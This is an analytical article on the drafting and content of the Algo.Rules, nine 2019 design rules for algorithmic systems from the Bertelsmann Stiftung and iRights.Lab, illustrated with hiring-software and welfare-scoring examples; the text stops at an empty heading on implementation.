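# The Algo.Rules of 2019: nine design rules for algorithmic systems and how they were drafted

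## From first studies to publication, 2017 to March 2019

The Algo.Rules are nine rules for designing and using algorithmic systems. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank, published them in March 2019 after about ten months of drafting. The drafters define an algorithmic system as software that uses one or more algorithms to analyse data and draw conclusions, together with the setting in which people use it. The rules apply only to systems that significantly affect people's lives or society, such as software that filters job applications, advises the police or the courts, or helps to diagnose disease, so a pocket calculator is exempt. The project's website, Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, gives the official English titles as Strengthen competency, Define responsibilities, Document goals and anticipated impact, Guarantee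 security, Provide labeling, Ensure intelligibility, Safeguard manageability, Monitor impact, and Establish complaint mechanisms.

The rules began in the "Ethics of Algorithms" project of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh. The project studied how algorithmic decision-making affects society and had been publishing discussion papers on the subject since 2017. One of the earliest, Vieth and Wagner's *Calculated participation* (2017), examined how algorithmic processes affect people's chances of taking part in society. The drafters later cited its criteria as an example of how to decide which systems matter enough for the rules to apply. The Stiftung's project initiated the work on a catalogue of rules and commissioned iRights.Lab to manage its development. The two organisations coordinated the process together, and in that sense it was the "joint" project that Carla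 Hustedt of the Stiftung described in December 2018 in reframe[Tech]'s *All I want for christmas is a quality criteria catalogue for algorithms* (2018), a post now on the website of the Stiftung's project on algorithms and the common good.

Two studies supplied the theory. One compared other groups' existing catalogues of principles for algorithms, and the other examined why some professions' codes of ethics become established and others don't.

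### Three earlier catalogues and their gaps

Noëlle Rohde, a project manager on the Stiftung's team, compared three English-language compendia (published lists of principles or quality criteria) in *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (Rohde 2018). She looked abroad because debate on the subject was much less developed in Germany, and she had a German successor in mind. For each compendium, she described who had written it and in what circumstances, what it demanded and of whom, and where it was strong or needed work.

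The oldest of the three began at a seminar at Dagstuhl, in Germany, in June 2016. Thirteen of the 39 participants signed the text, which is named after a conference series on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). It combines five principles (responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness) with a Social Impact Statement, a set of questions and tasks that developers work through during design, before launch and after launch. In January 2017, the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which advises Congress and the courts on computing, published seven principles, including redress for people harmed by a decision and disclosure of where training data came from. The 23 Asilomar principles, also from 2017, cover subjects from research funding to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run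 organisation concerned with threats to human survival, sent a draft to the participants of a conference, had them revise it in groups there, and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

Rohde found something to copy in all of them. She wanted the preamble to include FAT/ML's premise that a human being is responsible for every automated decision, to rule out the excuse that the algorithm was to blame. She also liked the practicality of the Social Impact Statement, which has developers name a responsible person and publish a contact for complaints. The ACM's principles cover both data and software, and the stages before, during and after programming. The ACM also acknowledged that full disclosure can conflict with data security and trade secrets. The Asilomar list stood out for requiring respect for human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and it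 was the only one to address researchers. For the format, Rohde recommended a list with short definitions and suggested combining open, statute-like wording with specific first steps.

Her most basic complaint was that a catalogue for socially sensitive uses has to cover the moral quality of an algorithm, not only technical qualities such as auditability or a low error rate. Fairness alone is not enough, in her view, because it is comparative, and a system can treat everyone alike while violating everyone's rights. (The Algo.Rules drafters later chose to leave moral norms out.) She also doubted that a code for one profession could do the job, because clients, political decision-makers and institutions plan, commission and use these systems, which limits what a programmer is free to do. She therefore proposed attaching the criteria to the process, so that everyone who takes part in designing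 a system shares responsibility for it, whatever their occupation.

None of the three compendia had a way to become binding as a whole. The ACM's principles used "should" throughout, Rohde observed, and gave a company no reason to comply when, for example, careful testing would delay a product's launch. Nor did any of the three groups explain how to prohibit a system that fails the criteria. Rohde wanted a German catalogue to include a short paragraph of practical steps, perhaps tailored to policymakers, public institutions and developers, and to allow a categorical ban wherever nobody can guarantee a system's ethical adequacy. She published a summary, reframe[Tech]'s *Quality Criteria for Algorithms* (2018), on the same day as the study, 17 July 2018, and in it named the Stiftung's own project among those that had to start from these lessons.

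The study is one person's careful reading of three texts. Rohde did not examine whether any company or public agency had followed them. The drafters nevertheless state on the Algo.Rules website that their analysis showed many compendia had failed because their authors neglected implementation or had no workable strategy for it. Rohde's comparison establishes that the three documents lacked such a strategy, but she did not investigate whether they failed or whether this was the reason. Her judgements of the Asilomar principles are also inconsistent. She counts the failure to name addressees among their most serious drawbacks, but in her conclusions she commends them for covering the range of actors particularly well.

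### Why some professional codes bind

Rohde left the question of how a code becomes binding to three scholars from outside the Stiftung, Filipović, Koska and Paganini. Their paper *Developing a Professional Ethics for Algorithmists*, from September 2018, examined the codes of medicine, social work, journalism, public relations, advertising and engineering. They chose these professions partly because their codes had proved effective and partly because the professions resembled algorithm design in some way. Social work, for example, also draws on people from several occupations and intervenes deeply in other people's lives, while medicine has one of the oldest codes and can do great harm. They deliberately left out computer scientists' existing codes so that they could start afresh and avoid following an approach that might be too narrow.

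They used "bindingness" to mean both how widely a profession recognises its code and how far its members act on it. Neither is easy to measure, and they ran no surveys of their own. They relied on what they called soft criteria, such as whether an association's rulings affect practice, whether the code is part of training, and whether practitioners know it at all.

They derived ten success factors from the six cases and from the contrasting case of etiquette for internet users, which has circulated since 1995 but never gained general acceptance. The factors are historical tradition, personal interest, situatedness, group character, professional training, institutionalization, sanctions, material context, scientific reflection and long-term commitment. Situatedness means that people inside and outside the profession know the code and argue about it. Group character is a sense of belonging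 together, which a profession may have from the start or build deliberately. Material context is chiefly money. They did not rank the ten factors, and they thought that strength in one could make up for weakness in another.

Medicine had several of these advantages at once. Newly licensed doctors in Germany are bound by the professional code of the medical chamber in their federal state, and do not swear the Hippocratic Oath, medicine's most famous text. Chamber membership is compulsory, and penalties for breaching the code range from a warning or reprimand, through fines of up to 50,000 euros, to a finding that the doctor is unworthy to practise.

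Very little of this exists for the people who make algorithms, and Filipović and colleagues were unsure that those people form a profession. The study's title uses an old word for them, "algorithmists", which once meant mathematicians who calculated by the written method of al-Khwārizmī instead of with an abacus. In a modern company they found the work spread over nine roles, from product owner and business analyst to programmer, test engineer and data scientist, and outside contractors often do part of it. A profession needs a boundary before it can have an association, a course of training or a code with sanctions. They left open whether anyone could draw such a boundary here, and whether it would be desirable. If not, they suggested, the codes of neighbouring professions such as computer science and software engineering would have to cover the subject. They thought it would be quicker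 for companies to add it to their own codes of conduct, which hold all employees accountable. Their doubts agree with Rohde's reasons for preferring a process to a profession.

### The case for an open process

The drafters also used the study to justify their open way of working. On their website, they say its analysis of codes such as the Hippocratic Oath and the German journalists' Press Code found participatory development to be "one of the most important factors of success". Hustedt repeated the claim in the post that announced the rules, reframe[Tech]'s *Algo.Rules* (2019).

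That goes beyond what Filipović and colleagues wrote. They discuss participation mainly under material context rather than giving it one of their ten headings. There they warn against a code that an association buys cheaply and quickly from a few experts and then "sells" to its members. In their summary of that factor, they advise including as many stakeholders as possible, note that this costs more, and recommend that outside experts organise it. A few remarks under other headings also support participation; under personal interest, for instance, they recommend an inclusive process over forcing developers into a "moral corset". But they also observe that a code is clearer when academics or experts prepare it.

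The case studies lend little support to the claim about participation. For each profession, the authors planned to record why the code arose, how the profession updates it, whom it addresses, what complaints and sanctions it allows, and how well practitioners know it. They did not list who took part in writing it as something to record, and in medicine, where they found the code highly binding, they attributed this to compulsory membership. Their call for participation is better described as advice, given for the plausible reason that people identify more readily with rules when the drafters have listened to them. The first workshop on the Algo.Rules also took place in May 2018, four months before the study appeared and when its authors were still consulting sources. The drafters may have known interim results, but it seems likelier that they had already settled on an open process and found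 encouragement in the study afterwards.

### Drafting and publication

At the workshop in May 2018, experts discussed the content of the rules. Over the summer, the project asked 40 people from politics, business, civil society and academia for intensive feedback. A further workshop in the autumn dealt with implementation, which Rohde had found to be a weakness in all three earlier catalogues.

By then the catalogue was behind schedule. The Stiftung had announced it for autumn 2018 in the preface to Rohde's study, but on 25 November it instead invited the public to contribute through an online survey. The drafters' accounts do not explain the delay, though running and evaluating the survey would account for some of it. In early December Hustedt presented the work so far at idalab, a data science agency in Berlin, and likened the future catalogue to the Press Code and the Hippocratic Oath.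 According to reframe[Tech]'s post on the talk, the draft already required transparency and explainability, called for responsibilities to be defined before a system goes into use, and said that nobody may use a system that people cannot control. All of these are in the published text.

The finished rules were launched at a press conference in March 2019. The German version, Algo.Rules' *Regeln für die Gestaltung algorithmischer Systeme*, is dated 7 March 2019. The Stiftung's catalogue gives the same date for the English edition, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algo.Rules* (2019), a free seven-page document. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* (2020), a handbook for public administrations from the same project, gives 2018 as the year the rules were published. This is almost certainly a slip, since Hustedt was still describing the rules as work in progress on 12 December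 2018.

Hustedt put the number of participants at 400 in the launch post of 14 March 2019, while the website gives "almost 500". The rise is probably due to the two further workshops and numerous consultations that the project held during 2019 to adapt the rules for developers and executives. Neither figure comes with a breakdown. The 40 experts of the summer would make up a tenth of the 400, so most of the rest presumably answered the online survey, a much smaller contribution than debating a draft in a workshop. The drafters say they also reached the public through panels and meetups, but not whether they counted the audiences as participants. They acknowledge that most of those who did the drafting were active in Germany.

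It is harder to establish what all these people changed. The drafters describe the stages of the process and thank the participants, but they name no proposal that they adopted or rejected, and no available record links a sentence of the final text to a workshop, a consultation or an online comment. The criteria on explainability, responsibility and control are unlikely to have come from the public, because they were already in the draft at the time of the December talk, which took place within about two weeks of the start of the online survey.

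## What the nine rules require

The catalogue's preamble sets out which systems the rules cover and whom they address. Each rule has a title, a one-sentence principle and a paragraph of detail, and most of the demanding requirements are in the detail. The German and English versions differ in several places, where the German is usually stricter.

### Scope and addressees

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's English text defines an algorithm as a set of precise instructions for solving a predefined problem. An algorithmic system may learn from data or follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance, so both a neural network and a program that rejects every applicant without a degree meet the definition. The definition also covers the system's setting, including how people interpret its results and turn them into decisions.

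The rules apply to systems that have a significant effect, whether direct or indirect. A system's impact should be estimated before design begins to determine whether it meets this condition, but the drafters do not specify who should do this. The Algo.Rules website lists points to consider: who uses the system, whether it makes decisions about people, which larger process and field it belongs to, and what its decisions could mean for individuals or society. These points can guide a discussion, but they do not define when an effect becomes significant, and the drafters' examples cover only easy cases. According to reframe[Tech]'s launch post, car navigation and spell-checking do not need the same level of control as systems in education or medicine.

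Among the systems the rules cover, those with more potential influence face stricter demands. In the English version, these systems should comply "more carefully", while in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's German original, people should check more closely how the rules have been put into effect. Neither version specifies which demands could be relaxed for a system of middling importance.

The preamble addresses everyone who significantly influences how a system comes about, how it works or what it does to people, and everyone who commissions one. It lists eight groups:

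- researchers
- people who collect, categorise and maintain data
- people who decide on a system's use and goals
- managers
- programmers
- people who test, develop and adapt systems
- designers who shape how users see the results
- people who use such systems in their daily work

Like Rohde, the drafters did not want a code for programmers alone. Operators and designers, they add, also influence what becomes of a result.

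Only three of the nine rules specify who must carry them out, while the other six state only what must happen. Rule 1 names those who develop, operate or decide on a system, rule 7 names everyone involved in its development and use, and rule 9 names the person or organisation using it.

For example, an employer might buy software that scores job applications, which the vendor has trained on the records of people the employer hired in the past. Recruiters read only the applications with the highest scores. *Der maschinelle Weg zum passenden Personal* (Knobloch and Hustedt 2019), a paper on hiring software, describes products of this general kind that were already on sale in Germany when the rules appeared. Knobloch and Hustedt point out that jobs determine people's chances in life, so the filter is plainly significant. But only the vendor could have estimated its impact before design, because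 the design was finished before the employer bought the software.

### Competency, responsibilities and goals (rules 1 to 3)

Rule 1 requires those who develop or operate a system, or decide on its use, to understand how it works and what effects it could have. The English version uses the obscure phrase "appropriate-to-scale understanding", but the German ("entsprechend abgestuftes Verständnis") means that the depth of understanding may vary, presumably with a person's role. The vendor's programmers must know the model in detail, while the employer's recruiters need to know what they can and cannot infer from a score. Knobloch and Hustedt likewise think that recruiters need not become data analysts, but should be able to judge a tool's legality and social consequences and know what the market offers. Organisations must cover these skills in training and in the induction of new staff (the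 English has only "should"). Exchange between disciplines should be continuous and open to interested or affected outsiders, who in this case could include applicants. The rule sets no minimum qualification and requires no record of the training.

Under rule 2, a natural or legal person (a human being or an organisation) must always be responsible for the effects of using a system. The responsible person must know what the task involves. The allocation of responsibility must be clear, and its documentation must be complete and open to people inside and outside the organisation. This also applies when several organisations share responsibility, as the vendor and the employer do here. Nobody may pass responsibility to the system itself, its users or the people it affects.

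Under that last clause, an employer that uses hiring software may not answer a rejected applicant by pointing to the score, or leave the recruiter who relied on it to take the blame. Knobloch and Hustedt count "blaming the algorithm" among the risks of such software, because complex code can hide questionable criteria, and people then take it to be objective. The preamble does give duties to people who use algorithmic systems every day. This mostly fits with the clause's protection of users, because the German verb, "abwälzen", means to offload a burden onto someone else. Management can hold recruiters responsible for how they read a score, but not for a faulty model.

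Rule 2 also has to cover who must act, because the other rules do not specify this. If the vendor and the employer do not agree in writing on who will test, explain and correct the filter, each can assume that the other will.

Before a system goes into use, Rule 3 requires the people in charge to define its goals, document its data and calculation models, and assess its likely consequences, including the risk of discrimination and effects on the common good. For machine-learning systems and in fields that change quickly, they must repeat the assessment at regular intervals. The English and German versions of this rule differ considerably. In the English version the assessment "should" take place, while in the German it must ("muss"). The German also has separate terms for this full assessment ("Folgenabschätzung") and for the preliminary estimate used to decide whether the rules apply, whereas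 the English uses "impact assessment" for both. The English requires documentation of "underlying values", while the German requires a record of how the people in charge weighed values against each other.

The employer would therefore have to write down what it regards as a good employee, and whether it gave up some diversity on the shortlist for a faster selection. The training data need particular attention. Knobloch and Hustedt recall a recruiting algorithm at Amazon that systematically screened out women's applications. Its training data described the existing, mostly male workforce, and the software identified being a man as a factor in success. Amazon stopped using it. Deleting applicants' sex from the data does not guarantee a fair result, because other variables can stand in for it. The invented filter also learned from past hiring, so an assessment under rule 3 ought to catch the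 same fault before launch. However, the rule does not require anyone to publish the assessment or to abandon a system it shows to be harmful.

### Security, labeling and intelligibility (rules 4 to 6)

The German title of rule 4 uses the word "Sicherheit", which can mean either safety or security. *Safety & Security*, from the German academy of science and engineering (acatech), explains the difference with a head of government's car. Its airbags provide safety, which is protection from hazards in the car itself, and its bullet-proof windows provide security, which is protection from attack. Rule 4 deals mainly with security. It requires the system and its data to be reliable and robust against attacks, access and manipulation. Rules 3 and 8 cover harm that a system causes while working as intended.

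Developers must build protection into the system's architecture, test it in a protected environment before use and document the precautions. The English principle requires further testing after launch, while the German one requires people to guarantee security continuously. The drafters later conceded that nobody can guarantee it completely. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, a guide for developers from June 2020, describes security as a continuing process of checking, patching and updating. For the job filter, this means keeping outsiders away from applicants' files and the training data. It is less clear whether applicants "manipulate" the filter when they tailor their CVs to it. According to Knobloch and Hustedt, applicants increasingly use algorithms of their own to do this.

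Rule 5 requires a label that lets people who interact with a system recognise that a decision or prediction comes from an algorithm, above all when the system imitates a human in speech or appearance. A clear notice on the employer's application page would probably be enough. Without one, few applicants would suspect that an algorithm was involved. In a representative survey from 2018 that Knobloch and Hustedt cite, only 35 per cent of Germans knew that employers use algorithms to select staff. Beining (2019) argues in *Wie Algorithmen verständlich werden* that people who do not know that a system has assessed them cannot respond, and Germany's equal treatment law then gives them little protection against discrimination by algorithms.

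The word "interact" leaves out some of the people a system affects. Software also helps determine who sees a job advertisement, and the people it passes over never reach a page that could carry a notice. The rule also doesn't specify when the label must appear or what it must contain. The drafters partly address this in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 guide, which recommends telling people first that a system is involved and then how it works.

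Rule 6 requires that people always be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions, so that they can question and check the results. It is the only rule that expressly requires publication. The public must have access to a plain-language description of the system's data, models, architecture and possible effects.

The drafters do not define "comprehensible", and its meaning depends on who needs to understand the system. Knobloch and Hustedt distinguish three purposes of transparency. It can help users apply a system properly, help the people affected challenge a decision or adapt to it, and help experts check the system. Users and affected people need to know the criteria and gain nothing from program code, but experts sometimes need both the code and the training data. A single published description is unlikely to meet the needs of all three groups.

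The Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 guide describes several ways to make a system intelligible. Developers can choose a model with clear, fixed criteria, explain in general how the system works, or explain a particular decision afterwards. In the last case, the employer might tell a rejected applicant that two more years of experience would have lifted the score above the cut-off. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute proposed such "counterfactual" explanations for systems that are hard to make transparent. Employers often object that applicants who know the criteria will game them, but Knobloch and Hustedt point out that nobody has shown this to be a danger in practice.

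The rule's most demanding clause calls for a check on whether a less complex and more easily understood system could reach the same goal without a significant loss in quality. The English version calls this check "important", while the German version requires it in every case. Neither version requires choosing the simpler system if it passes the check, and neither defines a significant loss. Suppose the learned model finds 90 of every 100 suitable applicants and a plain points system finds 86. The rule does not settle whether the four additional applicants justify the more complex model. An employer that buys finished software can make the comparison only between products, and only before it signs the contract.

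### Manageability, monitoring and complaints (rules 7 to 9)

Rule 7 applies for as long as a system is in use. Everyone involved in developing and using the system must jointly keep control of it and maintain an overview of the whole, even when several departments share the work. The system must never become too complex for people to oversee or change. If nobody can guarantee this, the English version says the system "should not be used", while the German version requires giving it up. Rule 7 is the only one of the nine that sets a condition under which people have to do without a system.

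How much the clause excludes depends on what control means. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 guide defines manageability as the ability to adjust a system to its goals and to switch it off. Where a component is hard to change, being able to replace it can suffice. The guide adds the off switch to the 2019 text, which mentions only oversight, control and change. By the guide's definition, a neural network could pass even if no one can explain why it gave an application 71 points, as long as the vendor can retrain it and the employer can turn it off. Its opacity would be a problem under rule 6. The employer may have more trouble with the word "jointly". If only the vendor can change the model, and does so without notice, the employer does not share control and would have to secure a share by contract or not buy the software.

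Once the system is running, rule 8 requires active monitoring of whether it achieves its goals and whether its use breaks the law. (In the German version, the system need only pursue its goals.) If someone discovers a negative effect, the people in charge must find the cause and adapt the system. The employer could compare the share of women among all applicants with their share among those the filter passed on. Good applicants whom the filter wrongly rejected would be much harder to identify, because the employer never saw them at work.

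Outside bodies should also be able to audit the system independently, comprehensively and effectively, with technical precautions to protect legitimate business secrets. This clause uses "should" in both languages. The Algo.Rules do not name an auditor, set an interval or require anyone to publish the findings. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 guide maintains that a system's effects can be reviewed without revealing its code. That is true of simply comparing acceptance rates, but an auditor who wants to know why the rates differ may well need to inspect the code and training data in confidence.

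Rule 9 places its duties on the organisation using the system, in this case the employer. It must offer an easily accessible point of contact, give affected people detailed information about a particular decision and the considerations behind it, and provide a simple and effective way to complain. It must also document complaints and what it did about them. The rule covers "questionable" decisions and those that affect a person's rights. The second category is narrower in the German text, where the decision must impair those rights ("beeinträchtigen").

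Organisations should be able to request the same information, either on a person's behalf or because they have a legitimate interest of their own. This matters in hiring, where an anti-discrimination office that collects many rejections might see a pattern that a single applicant would miss. Read strictly, the clause on organisations covers only requests for information, because the drafters introduce the right to complain later, without mentioning organisations. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 guide explicitly opens the complaints procedure to such organisations and to groups of affected people. The rule does not give an applicant the right to a new decision or to human review, and it sets no deadline for a reply.

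### How the rules depend on one another

The drafters want the rules treated as "a composite unit", and a single complaint about the job filter involves all nine. A rejected applicant has to know that software assessed the application, so the filter must be labelled (rule 5). The complaint then has to reach someone who is responsible for the filter (rule 2) and understands it well enough to answer (rule 1). That person can explain the low score only if the filter is intelligible (rule 6), and can say whether the score served a legitimate goal only if someone recorded the goals, data and value judgements beforehand (rule 3). Those records are of little use if an intruder has altered the data, so the system must also be secure (rule 4). If the complaint is justified, someone must be able to change the filter (rule 7) and check whether it has harmed other applicants (rule 8). An employer that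 set up an excellent complaints office under rule 9 but neglected the other rules could do little to explain or correct the score.

The rules can also conflict. Publishing a system's architecture under rule 6 may help an attacker whom rule 4 is meant to keep out. Rule 8 protects business secrets from auditors, but rule 6, which requires disclosure to the whole public, contains no such exception. The Algo.Rules give no order of priority for these conflicts.

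The drafters left much else open on purpose. They explain on the Algo.Rules website that they wanted the rules to be "as specific as possible and as general as necessary", and rules that cover job filters, police software and medical diagnosis could hardly prescribe one error rate or one interval between reviews. As a result, "significant", "comprehensible", "regular" and "questionable" mean whatever the people applying the rules decide. An employer could review its job filter every five years, publish a page of general description and truthfully report that it reviews the system regularly and has explained it to the public.

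## Why they were presented as design rules and not as moral principles

The drafters declined to specify which goals an algorithmic system may pursue, and they regarded this as a strength. On the Algo.Rules website, they describe the catalogue as "formal design rules" without moral norms, which in their view makes it "to a certain degree" universal and usable in different cultures. Hustedt made the same claim in the launch post on reframe[Tech]. In the preamble, the drafters are more cautious, calling the rules "formal criteria" that give ethical debate and law enforcement a basis to work from, without denying that the rules have moral content.

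### What "formal" means

Under Asilomar Principle 11, which Rohde praised, AI systems should be compatible with human dignity and other values. To judge whether a care home's monitoring software meets this principle, one has to decide what dignity requires, and two reasonable people may disagree. Rule 3 of the Algo.Rules, by contrast, calls for a written record of the system's goals and the values behind them. The same two people could agree that the record exists, even if one of them strongly objected to its contents.

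Formal rules can also be imprecise. People can argue over whether an explanation is "comprehensible" under rule 6, but their disagreement would be about how well others understand the system, not whether its purpose is good.

One serious argument for leaving goals out of a general catalogue is that nobody can prescribe sensible goals for all algorithmic systems at once. Krüger and Lischka, one of whom was on the Stiftung's staff, make this argument in *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*. One of their examples is the software that assigns pupils to secondary schools in New York. In its first year, the number of pupils left without a place fell from 31,000 to 3,000. The city's Independent Budget Office praised the software for giving many more pupils a school they wanted, but doubted that satisfying preferences was the best goal. Pupils with below-average marks mostly went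 to below-average schools because they had chosen them, which put children from poorer districts at a disadvantage. The city could instead have tried to make pupils' chances independent of their background.

Krüger and Lischka consider both goals defensible and want citizens, especially those affected, to choose between them through politics. A catalogue that had to cover school places, job filters and medical diagnosis could hardly have made such choices in advance. Formal rules can make a system reliable and comprehensible, but Krüger and Lischka also point out that a system can have these qualities without making much sense for society.

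### From a professional code to rules for a process

The project first looked to professional codes as a model. In July 2018, Rohde described a shared professional ethic as a promising way to regulate algorithmic systems and named the Hippocratic Oath and the Press Code as successful examples, although she already wanted to attach the criteria to the process. That September, the Bertelsmann Stiftung announced its study of such codes in *An ethics for algorithmists* and warned that the most important demands would otherwise "remain toothless". In December, Hustedt's post on reframe[Tech] still described the planned catalogue as "comparable to" the Hippocratic Oath and the Press Code. By the launch in March 2019, the drafters cited those codes only as evidence for an open drafting process. The drafters now say on their website that a professional ethic for programmers "would not be enough".

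The change was probably less abrupt than these dates suggest. Hustedt may have meant only that the catalogue should one day carry as much weight as the Press Code, and it could do that without being written for a single occupation.

The drafters addressed everyone involved mainly because, as Rohde had said, programmers control only part of the outcome. Clients and executives often decide whether a system should maximize profit, solve a problem quickly or put society's interests first, and a code for programmers would not apply to them.

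There was also no clear profession to write a code for. Filipović and colleagues illustrate this with Google's 2004 billboards, which asked passers-by to find the first ten-digit prime number in the digits of the constant *e*. The answer led to a website with a harder puzzle, and Google invited anyone who solved both to apply for a job, whatever their training.

These are good reasons to address a process, but they do not explain the separate decision to avoid moral norms. A catalogue can address everyone and still make moral demands, as Rohde had recommended. The only reason the drafters give for avoiding moral norms is that it makes the rules more universal. Several hundred participants may also have found it easier to agree on procedures than on values, although the drafters do not say so. Agreement on values was possible, since at least 90 per cent of those at the Asilomar conference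 endorsed the principle on human dignity. The open wording of the Asilomar principles, which Rohde counted among their weaknesses, may have helped.

### Which recommendations the drafters followed

The final text follows the preparatory studies closely on audience and structure, but much less closely on moral judgement and enforcement.

| Recommendation | Made by | Final text of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
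| Attach the criteria to the process and address everyone who shapes it | Rohde | Yes, in the preamble |
| Include researchers | Rohde | Yes, first in the preamble's list |
| Put the criteria in a logical order in time | Rohde | Largely, from competency to complaints |
| State that a human being is always responsible | Rohde | Mostly, in rule 2, which also allows an organisation to be responsible |
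| Include a criterion for moral quality | Rohde | No, though the preamble mentions human rights |
| Allow a ban where nobody can guarantee ethical adequacy | Rohde | Partly, in rule 7, for systems that people cannot control |
| Use sanctions or incentives | Filipović and colleagues | No |

The drafters wanted to be both specific and general. This resembles the advice they received from Filipović and colleagues, who wanted common ideas formulated "as clearly as possible and as broadly as necessary".

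Rohde wanted a ban to be possible where a system might undermine human rights or a society's moral values. Rule 7 instead prohibits systems that have become too complex for an organisation to oversee, even if they are harmless. It would still let an organisation keep a cruel system that it fully controlled, provided the law allowed it.

The drafters could have included sanctions without having the power to impose fines. Filipović and colleagues observe that the fear of public censure is often enough. The German Press Council, for instance, relies on reprimands. But a respected body has to issue the censure, and the drafters lost the most obvious candidate, a professional association, when they gave up the idea of a profession. They could still have proposed an independent office. In the preface to the study of professional codes, Rohde and her colleague Ralph Müller-Eiselt had regretted that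 people had no ombuds agency to turn to when someone broke an ethical code for algorithms. Rule 9 sends complaints about a decision to the organisation that uses the system, but nobody is responsible for hearing a complaint that the organisation has ignored the Algo.Rules.

### The moral norms in the rules

Taken literally, the claim that the Algo.Rules contain no moral norms is wrong, because several of the rules depend on moral views. In the preamble to the English text, the drafters also state that algorithmic systems should strengthen human rights and benefit society. This alone would not disprove the claim, since a preamble can express the drafters' motives without binding anyone.

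Rule 2 forbids organisations from shifting responsibility onto the people a system affects, which presupposes a view about who may fairly be blamed. Rule 3 requires attention to discrimination and the common good. Every system that sorts people treats them differently, and calling some of that treatment discrimination means judging it wrongful. The law can supply part of that judgement, but the rule also applies to harm to the common good that is not covered by any statute. Rule 9 presupposes that individuals have rights and that an organisation owes them reasons when it interferes with those rights.

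Even deciding how strictly to apply the rules takes moral judgement. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2020 guide tells developers to ask how far a system could affect basic rights, equality and justice. It also calls the Algo.Rules "ethische Gestaltungsregeln", or ethical design rules. In the launch post on reframe[Tech], Hustedt denies that the rules contain moral norms but also recommends them as a way to "embed ethical norms into code". Both statements can be true if the norms come from somewhere else and the rules only help to apply them, but rules 2, 3 and 9 already contain norms.

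It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the rules are formal, meaning that they contain moral norms about how to treat people when making decisions about them but hardly any about what those decisions should be. The rules require someone to answer for a decision, tell the people affected that software was involved, give reasons and hear complaints. People who disagree about welfare or policing could still accept all nine rules.

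This also limits how universal the rules can be. A government that does not think it owes its citizens an explanation would reject rule 9 on principle, however neutral its wording. The drafters acknowledge on the Algo.Rules website that the rules come from a European cultural context, and the qualification "to a certain degree" is necessary.

### A lawful system with an unjust aim

People often object to a system's purpose rather than to how well it was built. Better documentation, for example, would hardly have answered Rohde and Müller-Eiselt's objection to China's planned social credit system, with which they opened their preface to the study by Filipović and colleagues. They described a score of each citizen's trustworthiness that could make it hard for people with low scores to book a flight, get a loan or rent a flat.

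An invented case shows how the nine rules deal with such a purpose. Suppose a country's parliament allows the welfare office to pay less to people who are unlikely to find work, so that more money is left for those who will soon be paying taxes again. The courts have upheld the law. Software gives every claimant a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of finding a job within a year, and anyone who scores below 30 loses half their housing allowance. Age, illness and long unemployment all lower the score, so the people least able to earn money lose the most. (Forecasts of this kind are not far-fetched. The 2020 guide from the Bertelsmann Stiftung mentions Austrian software that sorted job seekers into groups, although its purpose was to help advisers recommend support.)

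The office can comply with every rule:

- It trains its staff (rule 1) and names the minister as the responsible person (rule 2).
- It records the aim, the data and the expected hardship, along with its judgement that the savings matter more (rule 3).
- It protects the data and tests the software before use (rule 4).
- Each letter to a claimant mentions the software (rule 5), and a public website explains the simple points system behind the score (rule 6).
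- Officials can change the points or switch the software off (rule 7), and outside auditors confirm every year that it achieves its aim and breaks no law (rule 8).
- A helpline tells a claimant that illness and three years without work led to a score of 22, then records the complaint and rejects it (rule 9).

The most promising objection rests on rule 8, which requires the people in charge to find the cause of any negative effect and adapt the system. Losing half a housing allowance is surely a negative effect, but the office can reply that the software is doing exactly what parliament wanted. The German text of the Algo.Rules supports that reply because it requires people to find the "Fehlerursache", the cause of the error, and here there is no error. The English text mentions only a cause, so a critic could argue that it does require the office to change the system. But the critic would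 need a standard by which an intended hardship counts as negative, such as the human rights in the preamble. Unless the rules include that standard, and so contain a substantive moral norm after all, they allow the office to leave the system as it is.

Still, the rules would make the scheme harder to disguise. The office could not present the cuts as the output of a neutral machine, because the minister is responsible for them and the file contains the reasons. The rules do not require the office to publish its aim, but rule 6 requires it to publish the possible effects, and under rule 9 a claimant can ask what considerations led to the decision. A welfare organisation could make the same request and take the answer to the press or to members of parliament. The debate would then be about a documented policy, which parliament could repeal but which none of the nine rules forbids.

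### How far the drafters' reply goes

The drafters describe the rules on the Algo.Rules website as a complement to other initiatives, and in the preamble as a basis for ethical considerations and for enforcing the law. On this view, parliaments, courts and the public decide which aims are acceptable, and the rules provide the information they need to do so.

This is a good reply where the law already forbids the aim. If the invented country had a law against disadvantaging sick people, the file required by rule 3 would give a court much of the evidence it needed. It also has some force where people have not yet agreed on a standard. Krüger and Lischka recall that courts in many US states had used software to predict reoffending for years before anyone systematically checked its errors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the share of Black people who were rated high-risk but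 did not reoffend within two years was twice the share of white people. A debate about what fairness should mean for these systems began only after that, and regular reviews under rule 8 might have started it sooner.

The reply is much weaker when the law permits the injustice, as it does in the benefits case. Only ethical debate is left, and the rules do not ensure that it takes place. Rule 1 recommends an exchange that is open to affected people, but the exchange is about expertise, and nobody has to consult them about the system's aim. Krüger and Lischka argued that the goals of a system that affects people's chances in life must be subject to public control, and that its developers have an ethical duty to make this possible. The drafters could have turned that into a tenth rule requiring a public debate on the goals, with the people affected, before a system goes into use. Such a rule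 would have been as formal as the other nine, since it would not have prescribed the outcome of the debate.

A debate could still end with a majority in favour of the cuts. To rule out the cuts, the catalogue would have needed something like the ban Rohde proposed for systems that endanger human rights. Such a ban would have made the rules less universally acceptable, though mainly to people who already reject the preamble.

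## Putting the rules into practice, 2019 to 2026

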